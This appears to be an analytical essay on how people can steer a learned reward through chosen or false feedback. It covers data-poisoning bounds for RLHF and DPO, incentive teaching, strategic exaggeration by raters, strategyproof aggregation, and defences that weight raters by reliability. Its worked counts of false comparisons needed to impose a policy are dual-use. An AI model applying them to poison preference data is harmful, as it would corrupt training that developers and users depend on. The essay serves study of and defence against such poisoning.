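If every label is true, a teacher can't make the learned weights point opposite to the true ones just by selecting examples. The weights that logistic regression learns are a sum of the feature differences in the data, each pointing from the rejected option to the preferred one and multiplied by a positive number. Each difference has a positive value under the true weights when its label is true, so the sum does too. The learned weights can therefore be almost at right angles to the true ones, but no further from them.

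A teacher can also exaggerate, as in the ridge regression example, where the label 8 taught a weight of 4. That label is a *misreport*, which is feedback that differs from the teacher's true judgment and is given to move the learner. The teacher in that example used it to teach the correct weight, but a teacher can also use misreports to instil a reward that the people affected would reject. The learner can't tell from the label alone what the teacher intends, because an 8 might also come from someone who wants it to learn a weight of 8.

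The right-angle limit disappears when the teacher can give false labels. Liu and Zhu's formula for the number of examples needed to teach logistic regression, λ|w*|²/0.2785, depends on the length of the target weights but not on whether they are right. Teaching the exact opposite of the weights in the earlier example would therefore also take 58 examples. A teacher who knows the learner, controls all its data and can choose any label can teach it any reward that it can represent.

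Few people are in that position. Usually many others give feedback too, and a paid rater sees two answers that someone else has picked.

### How many comparisons it takes to enforce a policy

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) works out how many comparisons an attacker would have to add to a data set to make a learner adopt a chosen policy. It covers two ways of learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the learner first fits a reward to the comparisons and then looks for a good policy under that reward. In DPO, the learner fits the policy to the comparisons directly. A setting β controls how strongly the new policy is tied to a reference policy, such as the model before this training. This β has nothing to do with a person's reliability.

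The table gives their bounds for tasks with a single step, such as answering one prompt. Here n is the number of existing comparisons, and ω is a set of reward weights that produces the target policy. D is the distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies, and t is the farthest the learner may end up from the target.

| Method | Without other feedback | With n existing comparisons |
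|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at most λ\|ω\|²/0.2785 | at most (λ\|ω\|² + 2n\|ω\|)/0.2785 |
| DPO | about λ(D − t)²/0.2785 | at least λ(D − t)²/0.2785 − n |

Without other feedback, the RLHF bound is the same as Liu and Zhu's formula. Existing feedback can raise it a great deal. For λ = 1, weights of length 1 and 10,000 existing comparisons, the bound is about 72,000 false comparisons, or about seven for every existing one. This is an upper limit, and the attacker needs no false comparisons if the existing data already favour the target.

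The number of false votes needed also depends on how precisely the attacker wants to control the learned reward. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 73 prefer A. It takes 47 false votes to put B ahead, but 171 to make the learner as confident in B as it was in A. An RLHF learner that isn't tied to a reference policy takes whichever action has the highest reward, so the attacker only has to put the actions they want ahead. When that learner receives no other feedback, Nika and colleagues' bound is proportional to the number of combinations of states and actions, and to the square of the margin by which the target policy must win.

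Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy. Part of this difference comes from how they set up the comparison. They use the same λ for both methods, but it penalises large reward weights in RLHF and large changes to the policy's parameters in DPO, so it isn't equally strict in both. If both methods use the same features and the target's parameters are a distance D from the reference policy's, the reward weights that RLHF needs have length βD. With no other feedback, λ = 1, D = 4 and β = 0.5, an attacker who wants to hit the target almost exactly needs 58 comparisons for DPO and at most 15 for RLHF. Multiplying DPO's λ by β² makes the penalties equivalent, and DPO then also needs 15, apart from rounding. The result therefore reflects how strongly the penalty restricts each method more than which method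 is safer.

The comparison is also between a lower bound for DPO and an upper bound for RLHF. The lower bound becomes useless when the data set is large; with 10,000 existing comparisons and the numbers above, it is below zero.

The attacker in these results knows everything about the environment and the learner, and can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. The rewards are linear and the policies are similarly simple. Nika and colleagues say it isn't clear whether such attacks are feasible for more general models, and they leave open the case of an attacker who can only flip a share of the labels. The bounds also don't require the false comparisons to look like ordinary feedback, so a developer might notice and remove them.

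### Steering with incentives

In an earlier form of the problem, the teacher changes the rewards the learner receives instead of what it believes. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) describes an agent with its own reward and an interested party who can add to it, as when a teacher offers gold stars for homework. The added rewards can't be negative, and their total is limited.

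The best use of a limited budget can be hard to find. Suppose the teacher has ten stars. One task takes six stars to motivate and is worth 10 to the teacher, and two others each take five stars and are worth 8. The first task gives the most value per star, but choosing it leaves too few stars for either of the others, which together are worth 16. This is the knapsack problem, and Zhang and Parkes use it to prove that finding the best incentives is NP-hard. The problem is much easier if the teacher already knows which policy it wants. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, solve that version with a linear program when the agent's reward is known.

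When the agent's reward isn't known, Zhang and Parkes have the interested party guess it, offer incentives that would work if the guess were right, and watch what the agent does. An unexpected response rules out the guess and other possible rewards. In experiments with up to 20 states and five actions, the process took only a few rounds. Zhang and Parkes assume that the agent doesn't think about future offers. An agent that did might hold back to get a better one.

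Incentives leave the agent's own reward unchanged, so it has no reason to continue once the incentives end. False feedback can have a more lasting effect because the learner keeps acting on the reward it inferred.

### When several people give feedback

Suppose you and another person each rate how cautious an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the system takes the average. You want 7 and the other person says 3. If you answer honestly, the average is 5. To get 7 you would have to say 11, which the scale doesn't allow, so you say 10 and the average is 6.5.

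The other person can do the same. If they still want 3 and know that you'll say 10, their best answer is 0. The average is then 5, the same as if you had both been honest, but the system now has two extreme ratings that don't match what either of you wants.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, found the same incentive in demonstrations. Their robot watches several people and tries to match the average of their feature totals, so a person can pull the average towards their own ideal by acting as if they liked or disliked something more than they do. The researchers also showed that a computer can quickly work out the best misleading demonstration.

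Using the median rating removes the gain from exaggeration, but it takes at least three ratings, because the median of two is normally their average. Suppose a third person says 5.

| Your rating | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

If you want 7, you can't raise the median above 5 whatever you say. You can only lower it, which you don't want.

Raters who only compare answers can't exaggerate a score, but they can get a similar effect by lying about a third answer. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), standard reward learning implicitly combines people's preferences by a *Borda count*, in which an answer gets a point each time someone ranks it above another. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A gets 8 points and B gets 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank C, everyone's real last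 choice, above A, then A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

### What one strategic rater can do

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, retold here with household chores, the first person cares only about the kitchen and the second only about the garden. Each values an hour of the robot's work in their preferred area at 1. The robot picks the plan with the highest total reported value, as in one existing RLHF method.

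| Plan | First person | Second person | Honest total | Total if the first person lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour in each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 45 minutes in the kitchen | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first person falsely reports disliking having the garden done, with a weight of −1. The lie gets them another quarter of an hour in the kitchen, and the second person gets nothing. With slightly different preferences, the same lie also works on a method designed to do as well as possible for whoever is worst off.

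Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited data from everyone. Their proof uses a construction similar to this example. Suppose one job is worth 0.1 to each of ten people and nothing to an eleventh, while another is worth 0.01 to the eleventh and nothing to the rest. The second job also has a side effect that nobody cares about. If the eleventh person claims to value the side effect at just over 1, the robot does the second job, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.01.

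The construction works only if one rater can report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, so limiting how strong a preference each person can report would weaken it. If all eleven could report at most 0.1 for anything, the lie would fail. The construction also requires something on which the other raters have no opinion. Similarly, in Nika and colleagues' results, an attacker needs fewer false comparisons where the existing comparisons don't contradict them.

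### The price of honest incentives

A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can do better by lying, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof RLHF method for k raters achieves only 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case.

Suppose each of ten people has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others. They all share the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each, so choosing it gives a total of 9.9. But a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite implies that, with three or more outcomes and no restriction on preferences, any strategyproof rule without randomness must let one fixed person decide. That person picks their own favourite, for a total of about 1. Rules limited to two outcomes can also be strategyproof, but it's possible that nobody wants either outcome. Choosing among such rules at random doesn't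 help in the worst case.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by restricting the problem to cases where the robot can set every feature independently of the others. Their method estimates each person's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and picks a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat off. Under that restriction, the robot only has to know whether more or less of each feature is better, and nobody can move a median toward their own preference by exaggerating. The chores don't meet the condition, because time in the garden leaves less for the kitchen.

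Without this condition, even a median can reward lying. Suppose three people have these weights, and the robot has the same two plans as before:

| | Kitchen | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second person | 0 | 1 |
| Third person | 0.5 | −1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With the median weights, half an hour in each place scores 0.45 and 45 minutes in the kitchen scores 0.375, so the robot splits its time. The first person prefers the 45 minutes in the kitchen, which are worth 0.75 to them, while the split is worth 0.7. If they report a weight of 0 for the garden, its median drops to 0 and the robot stays in the kitchen.

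Where the condition holds, a small incentive to lie remains, because the method has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons. With d features and n comparisons from each person, the possible gain shrinks like √(d/n) if the comparisons cover all the policies well. The guaranteed loss to the group, compared with the best policy, is on the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. More raters make the first term smaller but the second larger. With ten times as many raters, each would have to answer 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

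The first term also depends on the median of a large group being close to its average. The proof in the March 2025 version assumes this, but it can be false. Suppose 60 per cent of people like a feature slightly, with a weight of 0.1, and 40 per cent dislike it strongly, with a weight of −1. The average is −0.34, but the median is 0.1. The robot follows the median, so it provides as much of the feature as possible, however many people it asks. The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, which is also why they can't gain by exaggerating.

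In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe strategyproof methods in general as menus. Other people's reports determine which outcomes are on your menu, and the system gives you the one you say you like best, so you have no reason to lie. One such method treats every choice the system will face as a separate vote between two options. It counts only which side each person is on, not how strongly they feel, so the 60 per cent would win again. Another method follows the preferences of one person chosen at random. In the example with ten favourites, this still gives a total of about 1 instead of 9.9. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the system already knows the preferences people report, so they leave out the noise that makes Kleine Buening and colleagues' method only approximately strategyproof.

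Lying can also hurt the person who lies. Fickinger and colleagues consider people who demonstrate a task by doing real work and have to live with the result. Honesty is their best strategy if they care enough about that result compared with what the robot does later. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences for which lying could help fell from a third to a ninth when people cared equally about the result of their own work and the robot's later behavior. People who click on the better of two chatbot answers don't have to live with a result like this, so they lack this reason to be honest.

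If a system can check answers later, it can give more weight to the raters who were right. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies raters who report on matters such as traffic, where road sensors later show who was right. Taking the median of their reports keeps the raters honest, but total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds because the most accurate rater never gets more weight. When weights are based on past accuracy, honesty is still the best strategy and regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. This method doesn't work for questions such as how cautious an assistant should be, because no sensor can check the answers.

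### How much a rater needs to know

Raters may know too little about the learner to steer its reward. They rarely know how it is trained, what other raters have said, or how much their own answers count. This is a good reason to doubt that a rater could teach an exact set of weights, since even small misjudgments about a learner can make a lesson fail.

This objection is weaker against simple exaggeration. In the example with two ratings and an average, saying 10 brings the average closer to 7 than your honest rating of 7 does, as long as the other person's rating is below 5.5, so you need only a rough idea of what they think. If you're wrong and they say 6, the average is 8, whereas an honest 7 would have made it 6.5.

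Ordinary users adjust their feedback when they have some idea of how a system learns. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Some read that the algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it mainly used listening time. The first group used the two buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. People also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end, which suggests that they weren't simply following a hint. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour in this way on real platforms. Some said they ignore songs they like so they won't get too many similar ones.

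These people wanted the system to learn something useful about their own tastes. The experiment doesn't show that they succeeded, or that they would lie to override other people's preferences. Fickinger and colleagues give an example closer to overriding other people's preferences. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. They knew little about how it worked, but they could send it as many extreme messages as they liked.

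Paid raters may care more about their pay than about the model. Hao and Duan mention crowd workers who lie about their background or experience to get better-paid tasks, and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence. Neither example is direct evidence that people who rate chatbots try to change the chatbots' values.

A few deliberate misreports could easily go unnoticed because honest feedback is also unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa et al. (2025) found many apparent labelling errors in a widely used Anthropic data set, and removing them improved the trained models.

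Developers can estimate how reliable each rater is and give less weight to the less reliable ones, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes. This works best against people who are often wrong. Someone who answers honestly on most questions and lies only on the few they care about would look reliable, and might even gain influence. The usual ways of checking raters also require some control over them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers aren't feasible when the feedback comes from a chatbot's anonymous users.
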